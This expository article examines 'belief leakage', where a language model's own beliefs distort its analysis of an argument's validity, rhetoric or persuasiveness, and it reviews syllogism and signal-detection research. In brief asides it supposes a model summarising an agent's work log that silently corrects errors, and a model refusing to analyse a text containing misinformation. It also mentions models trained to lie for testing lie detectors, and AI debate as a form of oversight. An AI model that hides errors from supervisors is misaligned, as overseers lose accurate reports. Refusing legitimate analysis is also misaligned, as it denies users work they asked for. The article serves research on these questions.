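# Can Language Models Set Aside Their Own Beliefs When Asked to Analyze Form Rather Than Content?

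## What it means to analyze a text without judging its claims

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of writing to continue the text a user gives them. People ask them about the world, but also often about how a piece of writing works. A lawyer may want to know whether an opponent's argument is coherent, and a political scientist may want ten thousand speeches labeled by tone. Neither is asking whether the text is true. The open question is whether a model can answer such requests without letting its own beliefs change its description of the text.

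A short text that argues well for a false claim makes the difficulty concrete:

> Skeptics point out that the Great Wall of China is narrow, and they are right. But who has looked down from an airliner and failed to see a country road? The eye follows length, not width. Any structure that runs for thousands of kilometers is visible from the Moon. The Great Wall runs for thousands of kilometers. Therefore, it is visible from the Moon.

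The Great Wall is a few meters wide, far too narrow for anyone standing on the Moon to see. But a user could ask at least four things about this passage without asking whether the Wall is visible from there.

*Is the argument valid?* An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, even if the premises are in fact false. The last three sentences say that everything of a certain kind has a certain property, that the Wall is of that kind, and that the Wall therefore has the property. Accepting both premises and denying the conclusion would be a contradiction, so the correct answer is yes. A careful answer might add that the premise about long structures is false, but that does not affect validity. A model may answer no because it rejects the conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) separates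 validity, which depends only on an argument's structure, from plausibility, which it defines as truth in the actual world. One of its test arguments concludes from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" that "Some dogs are cats." This argument is valid, on the traditional assumption that canines exist, although its first premise and its conclusion are false.

If a user asks how persuasive the passage is, no single score is correct, but the user can reasonably expect a passage that defends a true claim with the same techniques and skill to score about the same. A model that lowers the score because the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon is grading the claim instead of how well the passage argues for it. However, readers who know the facts will resist a false claim no matter how well an author argues it, so a request that doesn't name an audience leaves some room for the claim's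 truth to affect the score.

The correct answer to "What does the author claim?" is that the Wall is visible from the Moon, and that length rather than width determines what the eye can pick out. An analyst who believes the claim is false can misreport it by making it more accurate. "The author suggests that the Wall may be visible from orbit" is easier to defend than the original, but it is a worse summary because it weakens the claim and replaces the Moon with orbit.

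When a user asks what devices the text uses, the model can answer that the author concedes a point to the skeptics before turning it against them, asks a rhetorical question, appeals to the familiar view from an airplane window, and briefly contrasts length with width. The model's own beliefs are most likely to show in the words it chooses for these devices. It may call the comparison with the country road a "false analogy" and the concession a "show of fairness," though it would have used neutral names for the same moves in a text defending a true claim. The harsher labels may be deserved, but the user asked for a list of devices.

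### The terms

*Form* is how a text is built: its logical structure, rhetoric, style and stance markers (words such as "surely" or "perhaps" that show an author's attitude). *Content* is what the text claims, which can be true or false, agreeable or objectionable. *Bracketing* is analyzing a text as requested without letting one's own view of its claims affect the result.

The last term comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who made it a method of phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. In *Ideas I* (1913), Husserl asks philosophers to suspend their ordinary conviction that the world is real, without doubting or abandoning it, so that they can examine how the world appears to them (Zahavi, *Edmund Husserl*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Overgaard (2015), in *How to do things with brackets*, compares this to quotation. Someone who writes that Karen said "Snow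 is white" is making a claim about Karen, not about snow. Overgaard also insists that people must bracket even well-established knowledge, and that doing so restricts only how they describe a thing, without changing the thing itself. Likewise, a faithful summary of the Great Wall text keeps its author's certainty.

From here on, a *model belief* is a claim that a model treats as true when asked about it directly in a separate conversation. *Credence* is the model's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. If a model puts the chance that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon at 2 percent, its credence in that claim is 0.02.

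*Belief leakage* occurs when a model's belief about a text's content changes its analysis of the text's form. Belief has leaked if the analysis of the same text would have been different had the model believed the claim more or less strongly. Nobody can observe this directly in a single answer, so researchers need experiments that test for it indirectly. Leakage can also produce correct answers. A model that calls an argument invalid whenever it disbelieves the conclusion will be right when such an argument happens to be invalid.

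### How training gives a model its beliefs

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The text says in many different ways that Paris is in France, and a model that predicts these statements well comes to consistently affirm that claim and deny alternatives to it. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by preference optimization, which pushes the model toward answers that people rated more highly. Some of the post-training data teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

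Plain factual beliefs seem to come mostly from pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model a true statement and a false one that differed only in its subject. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from the true run into the false run, one at a time, and mapped where the fact was stored by seeing which pieces shifted the answer from "false" toward "true." For the Llama model, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. They also computed a "truthfulness direction," a pattern of internal activity that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Post-training changed this direction little, but it changed the corresponding direction for refusing requests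 more.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances the most, and did so early. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became much more neutral on immigration. Its probability of giving a neutral response rose by 0.38 in roughly the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, became hardly any more neutral and instead became more supportive. Standard preference optimization then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets expressed nearly the same stances. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the stances differed, preference optimization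 did shift the models.

The stance a model learns can be more lopsided than its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers, varying the share that matched one demographic group's majority view from 0 to 100 percent. On questions covered in training, all three models leaned further toward the better-represented group than the data did, at least when they answered without reasoning first. In Llama-3.1-8B, a further round of direct preference optimization (DPO, a common preference-training method) on perfectly balanced data barely changed this lean, but a second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove it.

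Preference training may have more effect on how far a model's beliefs leak into its analysis than on the stances it takes. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that DPO amplifies the influence of a model's beliefs on its ratings of arguments more than any other training stage. This does not contradict Bhatia and colleagues, who measured what models say about an issue, not how they grade other people's arguments about it. It does suggest that training shapes a model's beliefs separately from their influence on its analysis, so developers might be able to change one without the other.

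### Whether to call them beliefs

Many philosophers and computer scientists object to using the word "belief" for language models. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that terms such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) goes much further, arguing that words have literal meaning only when they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If this is right, a model that outputs "the Wall is not visible from the Moon" has not said anything, so it has not stated a belief.

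The opposing camp, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked about every case in 16 ways. Some prompts requested a probability, others a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from a model's answers to some prompts and read as a degree of belief, could predict its answers to others. For the most capable models, this number ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of that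 predictive power. Weaker models were noisier, and their decisions shifted with the wording of equivalent questions.

This is good support for the working definitions above, at least for capable models and yes-or-no unknowns. It does not settle the philosophical dispute, and Smolin and Wilder do not say that it does, but the definitions do not depend on settling it. A disposition to deny that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon can distort a verdict on validity whether or not it counts as a belief.

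A more practical worry is that a model's beliefs can be unstable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily modifies what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder found something similar when they let two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason before stating a probability: about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, addresses this by looking for answers that stay consistent across related questions, which larger models give more often. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also requires a belief to carry over to related tasks, survive challenge, and resemble genuine knowledge inside the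 model. One model in that study, trained on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. A belief measured in one kind of conversation may therefore not be the one the model uses in another, so a study of leakage that asks only once, in one wording, provides weak evidence.

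### What leakage is not

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a user writes "I think this essay is nonsense, is the argument valid?" and the model switches its answer to no, the user's opinion has influenced the analysis. In leakage, the model's own opinion influences the analysis, and that opinion may contradict the user's.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) shows the difference between analyzing a statement and judging it. The experiment gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whatever X is. With the verb "believe," accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true. The models were checking X when the question was about the user, so they overrode what the user had just said.

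The same experiment helps distinguish leakage from lack of skill. Across "believe" and three similar verbs, the models answered correctly 48.3 percent of the time when the claim was false. Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised that figure to 80.7 percent, while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2 percent. If the models had lacked the skill, telling them not to fact-check would not have helped so much. Nguyen and Salim call the failure task confusion. They did not test the closed models from the leading laboratories, which may behave differently.

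Some analytical failures are failures of skill. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models able to sustain a debate could not show that they understood the quality of its arguments, or whether a claim had supporting premises. A model like that will misjudge texts it agrees with as well as texts it rejects. But a model that cannot work out an argument's structure may also judge the argument by how plausible its conclusion is. Better reasoning would then reduce the influence of the model's beliefs on its analysis without improving its ability to set them aside.

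Refusal is easier to recognize. A model that declines to discuss the Great Wall text because it contains misinformation has produced no analysis that its beliefs could distort. Du and colleagues found that post-training changes the refusal direction but largely preserves the truthfulness direction, which is another reason to distinguish refusal from leakage. Studies that count refusals as wrong answers may overstate leakage, particularly on offensive topics, where a model may refuse whether or not it judges the text to be true.

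### Summarization, annotation and critique

Analyzing a text without judging its claims matters in practice mainly for three tasks. Summarization restates a text's claims in fewer words. Annotation labels large numbers of texts for features such as stance or tone. Critique assesses how well an author has made a case.

People who supervise AI systems depend on all of these, because the systems write far more than anyone can read. A supervisor who asks for a summary of an AI agent's work log needs to know what the agent reported, including anything it got wrong. If the summary corrects those errors without saying so, the supervisor won't see them. Researchers in this field also now routinely use models to annotate text. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o label every response as supporting, neutral or opposed, and they checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with 92 percent of the labels. Nguyen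 and Salim used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to sort models' written reasoning by strategy.

Critique matters most where supervisors do not know the right answer. One proposal for such cases is to have two AI systems debate a question before a judge. Carro and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using four frontier models and 145 moral and opinion-based scenarios. They found that the debaters were more persuasive when their assigned side matched their prior beliefs. The judge was also an AI model, instructed to weigh argument quality, evidence and logical coherence. If a judge cannot set aside its own beliefs, it would favor the side it already agreed with, and the supervisor would learn little from its verdict about which debater argued better.

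## How belief leakage is measured and when it counts as an error

Suppose a model scores the Great Wall passage 3 out of 7 for how well it is argued. To find out whether the model's disbelief in the conclusion lowered that score, researchers first need to define precisely what an unaffected score would be.

Let *Y* be the model's rating or label, such as a persuasiveness score or a verdict of "valid." Let *F* be the form of the text, meaning every feature of its construction on which the requested analysis should depend. Let *B* be the model's credence in the claim that the text defends. The ideal is then:

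P(*Y* | *F*, *B*) = P(*Y* | *F*)

A model meets this condition if, among texts with the same form, knowing how strongly it believes the claim does not help predict the rating it gives. In statistical terms, the rating *Y* is independent of the belief *B* given the form *F*. The model may still give the same text 4 points on one run and 5 on the next. Texts that defend claims it believes may also score higher on average, provided they are better built.

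This is hard to test. If researchers leave something out of *F*, such as how specific the evidence is, two texts they treat as alike may deserve different scores. Leakage is also causal, whereas independence concerns only correlation, so a leftover correlation between belief and rating points to leakage only when nothing else that accompanies belief could have produced it.

### A worked example

Researchers often cross two levels of form with two levels of belief. Here are four average ratings on a 7-point scale, all of them invented:

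| | Model believes the claim | Model disbelieves the claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Weak argument | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3 | |

The effect of form is 5 minus 3.5, or 1.5 points. The effect of belief is 5.5 minus 3, or 2.5 points, when it should be zero. The model's scores do reflect quality, since strong arguments score higher than weak ones in both columns. But it gives a weak argument for a believed claim 5 points and a strong argument for a disbelieved claim only 4, so using it to rank essays on different topics would put some in the wrong order.

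The gap between strong and weak arguments is also smaller when the model believes the claim (1 point) than when it does not (2 points), which might suggest that the model reads more critically when it disagrees. Psychologists drew the same conclusion about people for decades, but later work has cast serious doubt on it.

### Worse judgment or a shifted threshold

The human evidence comes largely from syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1983 experiment that set the pattern for later work. Participants seemed to reason about an argument only when they found its conclusion unbelievable. They accepted 92 percent of both valid and invalid syllogisms when the conclusion was believable, but 46 percent of valid ones and 8 percent of invalid ones when it was not.

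Signal detection theory offers another way to read such results. It assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of strength, and that the judge accepts any argument whose impression exceeds some threshold. A judge can do badly because good and bad arguments leave similar impressions, or because the threshold is too high or too low. Two formulas separate these problems:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

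*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

*H* is the share of good arguments the judge accepts, and *FA* (for "false alarms") is the share of bad arguments it accepts. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling good arguments from bad. A lower *c* means the judge accepts arguments more readily, whatever their quality.

In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) give the example of a lenient judge who accepts 80 percent of sound arguments and 40 percent of unsound ones, and a stricter judge who accepts 60 and 20 percent. Both are equally able to tell sound arguments from unsound ones (*d′* = 1.09), but they differ in how readily they accept arguments (*c* = −0.29 for the lenient judge and 0.29 for the strict one). A still more lenient judge with the same *d′* would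 accept about 95 percent of sound arguments and 71 percent of unsound ones. The gap between the percentages would be 24 points instead of 40, and a researcher who only subtracted percentages would wrongly conclude that this judge was less able.

A threshold shift alone cannot explain the 1983 figures, because people accepted 92 percent of both valid and invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, which gives a *d′* of zero. However, Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, believable conclusions did not change people's ability to tell valid from invalid syllogisms, though the effect varied with individual reasoning ability. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) removed the threshold from the task by showing people two syllogisms at once and asking which was valid. Its first two experiments found no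 belief bias.

Wolfe and Kurby found much the same with everyday arguments about spanking and television violence. Students judged whether a one-sentence reason supported a claim. Those who believed the claim did no better or worse than those who disbelieved it, but they accepted more arguments for it, both sound and unsound. Results for political arguments are less clear. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) found, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, that people with stronger beliefs discriminated better between good and bad arguments, but a different analysis of the same data gave a different result.

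For language models, the distinction matters mostly because it determines the remedy, though both problems are leakage. If belief only shifts a model's threshold, its rankings of arguments for the same claim remain useful, and a user can avoid comparing scores across claims. If belief weakens the model's ability to tell good arguments from bad, adjusting the scores won't restore that ability.

Researchers need to adapt the human methods before using them on models. Trippas and colleagues point out that a two-by-two design cannot separate a lower threshold from a belief that makes every argument for a claim seem stronger. The formulas above also assume that impressions of good and bad arguments are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption on models' confidence in their own correct and incorrect answers, and it failed for every model. When the assumption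 fails, *d′* is too high for strict judges and too low for lenient ones, so a belief that shifted only the threshold could appear to have reduced the model's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Studies of models should therefore collect graded confidence ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

### Finding out what the model believes

All of this requires a value for *B*. The most direct way to get one is to ask the model about the claim in a separate conversation. Carro and colleagues asked every debater model about each of 300 scenarios five times, took the most common answer, and then tested it with paraphrases. They discarded every scenario on which any model changed its stance, which left the 145 they used in the debates.

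A stated probability is more informative than a yes or no, and Smolin and Wilder found it a good summary for the most capable models. But it can be inflated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forecasting model EF-8B was right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence was 0.93, and 44 percent of the time when it was 0.75. Its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a readout of its internal state did. Stated probabilities are therefore safer for ranking claims by credence than as exact values. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes also checking whether a model's choices track the facts more closely than its stated probabilities can explain. If they do, the model has information that it did not report, and that information could also affect its ratings.

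Researchers can measure a model's confidence in a statement from its token probabilities instead of asking it for a number. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, so researchers can compare the probabilities of "True" and "False." However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that earlier studies computed this confidence in several ways. Some used the probability of the model's own answer, some used the probability of a single "True" token, and some used the shares of probability assigned to a list of options. One estimated it from ten sampled answers because the token probabilities were unavailable. "The model's confidence" can therefore refer to different quantities in different studies.

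A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. It can detect information that the model's answers don't reflect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about validity, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe on the same model scored a randomly chosen valid argument higher than an invalid one about 96 percent of the time. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap for the truth of statements with and without negation. Probes identified the truth almost perfectly in all six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, but several of the base models answered badly until they were post-trained.

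Still, probes measure belief only indirectly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transfer poorly to new domains and tasks, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that less capable models may have no consistent internal direction for truth. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading closed models. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use, and which therefore cannot leak into its analysis. The best available compromise seems to be asking the model about a claim in several wordings and cross-checking with a probe where possible.

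### Assuming that the model believes what is true

Researchers need to measure what a model believes because they can't safely assume that it believes true claims and disbelieves false ones. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models of the GPT-3 era 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the best model answered truthfully only 58 percent of the time. Those models are obsolete, but the assumption still needs checking for each new model and set of claims. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes the concern that even models trained to lie, which researchers use to test lie detectors, may not hold the beliefs that they supposedly lie about.

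Wrong assumptions about what a model believes usually make leakage look smaller than it is. In the invented example, suppose the researchers had sorted claims by truth instead of by the model's beliefs, and the model was wrong about a fifth of the claims in each column. The "believed" column would average 5 instead of 5.5, and the "disbelieved" column 3.5 instead of 3. The measured effect of belief would fall from 2.5 points to 1.5 with no change in the model. A model with few firm beliefs could also be mistaken for one that sets its beliefs aside.

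The assumption that a model always believes what is true also makes it impossible to tell whether a difference between its ratings of true and false claims comes from its beliefs or from something about true claims themselves. The most informative cases are therefore those where the model is wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to establish a model's "default belief," but then discards questions where that belief is false. This suits its aim of testing whether detectors can recover correct knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role, but a study of leakage should keep those questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more useful approach for this purpose, counting a statement as a belief whenever the probe classifies it as true, even if it is false. Zahraei and colleagues mostly infer beliefs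 from what training would favor, but they also trained a model on documents about a fictional person, about whom there are no real facts.

### Differences that look like leakage

Even when *B* is measured well, a supposedly matched pair can differ in other ways. The easiest way to reverse a claim is to add "not," as Zahraei and colleagues do with "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19." But this changes the wording as well as the claim, and models are sensitive to wording. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models questioned in English leaned toward "no" both when asked whether they agreed with a statement and when asked whether they disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean heavily toward "yes" and others toward "no." The wording of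 the question given to a model judge matters too. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tests for this by asking judges both whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic.

Human raters gave both bleach sentences the lowest score, so the word "not" did not make one of them a visibly better argument. Models could still react to "not" in a way that people do not. A better control is to include pairs in which the negated sentence is the false one.

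Arguments for true claims also tend to start from better premises. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that the world heavily constrains true claims, while a misleading argument can start from false premises if that suits the persuader. A model that rates the misleading argument lower may be responding to a false premise rather than the conclusion. Wolfe and Kurby avoided this problem by using only reasons that were accurate or acceptable on their own and varying whether those reasons supported the claim.

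Many false claims in these studies are also dangerous, and a model may give an argument for drinking bleach a low score because a high one would look like an endorsement. Research on refusals suggests how such caution would affect scores. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering, but the prompts had much less effect on how well models told safe requests from unsafe ones. The 13 included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each tested on only about 30 requests. If caution affects ratings as these prompts affected refusals, it will lower the scores of good and bad arguments alike, just as a belief that shifts the threshold would. Harmless false claims, such as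 the one about the Great Wall, can separate the effect of caution from that of belief.

"How persuasive is this?" can also be a request to predict readers' reactions, and readers may well resist a false claim. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had two law graduates compare pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. If experts cannot agree on such predictions, human ratings are an unreliable standard for judging a model's. Naming the audience, or asking about technique instead of effect, makes the request less ambiguous.

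Finally, chance can make an unbiased model look biased. Logic studies often report a content effect, which measures how much accuracy differs between groups of problems. When this score averages absolute differences, it cannot be negative, so random errors push it above zero. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated that an unbiased model with 98 percent accuracy would still have an expected content effect of about 2.3 on a competition test with roughly 48 problems per group. Only four submissions to that part of the competition had a significantly larger content effect than an unbiased model would.

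### When truth belongs in the analysis

A more basic objection to the independence ideal is that some analyses of an argument should depend on whether its claims are true, and a model that ignored truth would do them badly.

Theories of informal, everyday argument support this objection. Wolfe and Kurby describe a widely used account in which an informal argument is sound if its reason is acceptable, the reason supports the claim, and the argument considers counterarguments. Nobody can judge whether a reason is acceptable without some view of the facts. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, adds that how well a reason supports a claim also depends on content. Although "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same structure as "this drug is safe, because trials have found no side effects," the drug argument is better if there were many careful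 trials. It is worthless if there were none.

Hahn's preferred account is Bayesian, which treats an argument as evidence that should change a person's credence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after hearing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

An argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 (another invented number) raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.8, but a credence of 0.02 to only about 0.08. If an argument's strength is how much it changes a reader's credence, this argument is weaker for a reader who starts out doubtful, and a model that doubts the conclusion is not making a mistake when it scores the argument lower.

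This justifies less leakage than it first appears to. The likelihood ratio is 4 for both readers, and Hahn notes that some measures of argument strength leave out the prior credence. A model can therefore assign a claim a very low probability and still report that an argument provides good evidence for it. This requires background knowledge, such as how drug trials work, but not the model's opinion of the conclusion.

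Premises are harder to separate from conclusions. In a valid argument, the credence that all the premises are true can never exceed the credence in the conclusion. A model that gives the Great Wall claim a credence of 0.02 must give the two premises together 0.02 or less, so it cannot consistently accept both. Its disbelief in the conclusion is then a legitimate reason to look for a bad premise, and it should find one in the premise about long structures. For analyses of this kind, the rating should ideally be independent of the model's credence in the conclusion once both the form and the acceptability of the premises are fixed. Researchers could test this by asking for separate scores for the premises, the support they provide and the handling of counterarguments. Disbelief in the conclusion may lower the score for the premises but should not lower the other two.

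Whether the effect of a model's beliefs counts as an error therefore depends on the request. The table orders requests from those where truth never matters to those where it may matter.

| Request | What may affect the answer besides form |
|---|---|
| Is the argument valid? | Nothing |
| Which rhetorical devices does the text use? | Nothing, if the labels are neutral |
| What does the author claim? | Nothing |
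| Does the reason support the claim? | Background knowledge about the evidence, but not belief in the claim |
| How persuasive would a given audience find it? | The audience's beliefs, but not the model's |
| Is the argument cogent (are its premises acceptable, and do they support its conclusion)? | Whether the premises are acceptable |
| How good is the argument overall? | The premises and, unless the user excludes it, the truth of the conclusion |

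Grading an answer against a reference that the user supplies belongs near the top of the table, and Lee and colleagues (2026) test it by replacing the correct reference with a wrong one. Instructions can also move a request up the table. If a user asks only for an overall score, a low score for an argument that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 is reasonable. But Zahraei and colleagues explicitly told models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with the claim, and under that instruction the claim's falsehood no longer justifies a low score.

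## Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is false

Validity is the easiest kind of analysis to test for leakage, because logic determines the correct answer and researchers don't need human raters to score a model. They can also change whether the conclusion is true while keeping the argument's structure the same. Most use syllogisms, whose two premises relate three terms with "all," "no," "some" and "some ... not." The quantifiers and the positions of the terms combine into 256 forms, 24 of which are valid if each term refers to something that exists.

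Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give a simple example for each combination of validity and plausibility:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. Therefore, Luna is an animal. | All birds can swim. Eagles are birds. Therefore, eagles can swim. |
| Invalid | All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. Therefore, some pets are dogs. | All rocks are soft. All clouds are soft. Therefore, rocks are clouds. |

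Someone who judged validity only by whether the conclusion is true would be right about the Luna and rocks arguments but wrong about the eagles and pets arguments. Leakage therefore shows up as lower accuracy on arguments like the eagles and pets ones. The end of the Great Wall passage is the same kind of case as the eagles argument.

The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard ran the 1983 experiment described earlier, which tested people. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues first applied the idea to language models in 2022. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, the version of that study published in 2024 found that models share the human bias, both on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing an if-then rule. In another 2024 study, models choosing among several conclusions favored the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises.

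### The content effect in ten open-weight models

In a 2025 experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues took all 64 possible pairs of premises and filled each with ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They did this once with a true conclusion and once with a false one, producing 1,280 syllogisms, about 42 percent of them valid. They set aside 30 percent of the syllogisms and used them to test ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition the models could reply only "valid" or "invalid," and in the other they reasoned step by step first.

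The content effect (CE) compares a model's accuracy *A* across the four groups:

CE = ½ [(*A*(valid, plausible) − *A*(valid, implausible)) + (*A*(invalid, implausible) − *A*(invalid, plausible))]

It is 0 when plausibility makes no difference on balance, and 1 when the model calls every argument with a plausible conclusion valid and every other argument invalid. Here are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B when it answered directly, in percent:

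| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.00 | 60.92 |
| Invalid | 67.50 | 98.04 |

The model scored 39.08 points lower on valid arguments when the conclusion was implausible, and 30.54 points lower on invalid arguments when the conclusion was plausible. The average drop is 34.81 points, so the content effect is 0.348. The same formula would give 0.65 for the people in the 1983 experiment, although they judged a different set of syllogisms.

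Belief affected people's accuracy more on invalid arguments (84 points) than on valid ones (46 points), so their main weakness was accepting invalid arguments for claims they believed. In nine of the ten models, plausibility mattered more on valid arguments, so these models mainly failed by rejecting valid arguments for false claims. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 29 percent of those with a false one. On invalid arguments, plausibility changed its accuracy by only 12 points.

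Qwen2.5-32B accepted more arguments, both valid and invalid, when the conclusion was plausible. This is consistent with a shifted threshold for acceptance, but four averages are not enough to show whether its ability to distinguish valid from invalid arguments also changed. The experiment also sorted conclusions by whether they were true rather than by what each model believed, though this should matter little for statements such as "Some dogs are cats."

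Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training data. Most texts that contain a valid argument also have true premises, so the data contain few valid arguments for false conclusions, and a model may learn to treat truth as a sign of validity. They did not test this explanation.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, greatly reduced the content effect. The effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B (the accuracies printed beside the 0.014 imply 0.018). Across the ten models, it ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when they answered directly and from −0.006 to 0.147 when they reasoned first.

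This doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned to set their beliefs aside. A model that gets nearly every argument right can't be much more accurate on one group than on another, so better logic alone can shrink the content effect. With Qwen3-32B, however, reasoning raised overall accuracy from 91 to 96 percent but left the content effect at about 0.06. Its accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions fell slightly, from 90 to 87 percent, while its accuracy on the other three groups rose.

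Inside the models, the patterns of activity that represent validity and plausibility were about as similar with chain of thought as without it, as a later section discusses. Reasoning therefore seems to help models reach the right verdict without separating the two concepts internally.

Asking a model to reason does not guarantee that it will. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried three wordings of the instruction to think first, and with two of them Qwen2.5-7B answered most questions directly. They also told the Qwen-3 models to think concisely to save computation, so those models might have done better with longer reasoning.

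### A competition to separate content from form

Task 11 of the 2026 edition of SemEval, an annual series of language processing competitions, required entrants to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid regardless of its plausibility. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from them. Three further subtasks added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both. The organizers supplied 960 training syllogisms and a test set of 191 for the basic English subtask (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*).

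The organizers' content effect is broader than the one above. Half of it measures the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, regardless of which group did better. The other half measures the gap between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. Suppose a system got all valid arguments right and 80 percent of invalid ones, however plausible they were. Its content effect would be 0 under Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula but 10 points under the competition's, because the competition's formula also counts a bias toward answering "valid" that has nothing to do with belief.

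To rank the systems, the organizers combined accuracy and content effect, both in percentage points:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

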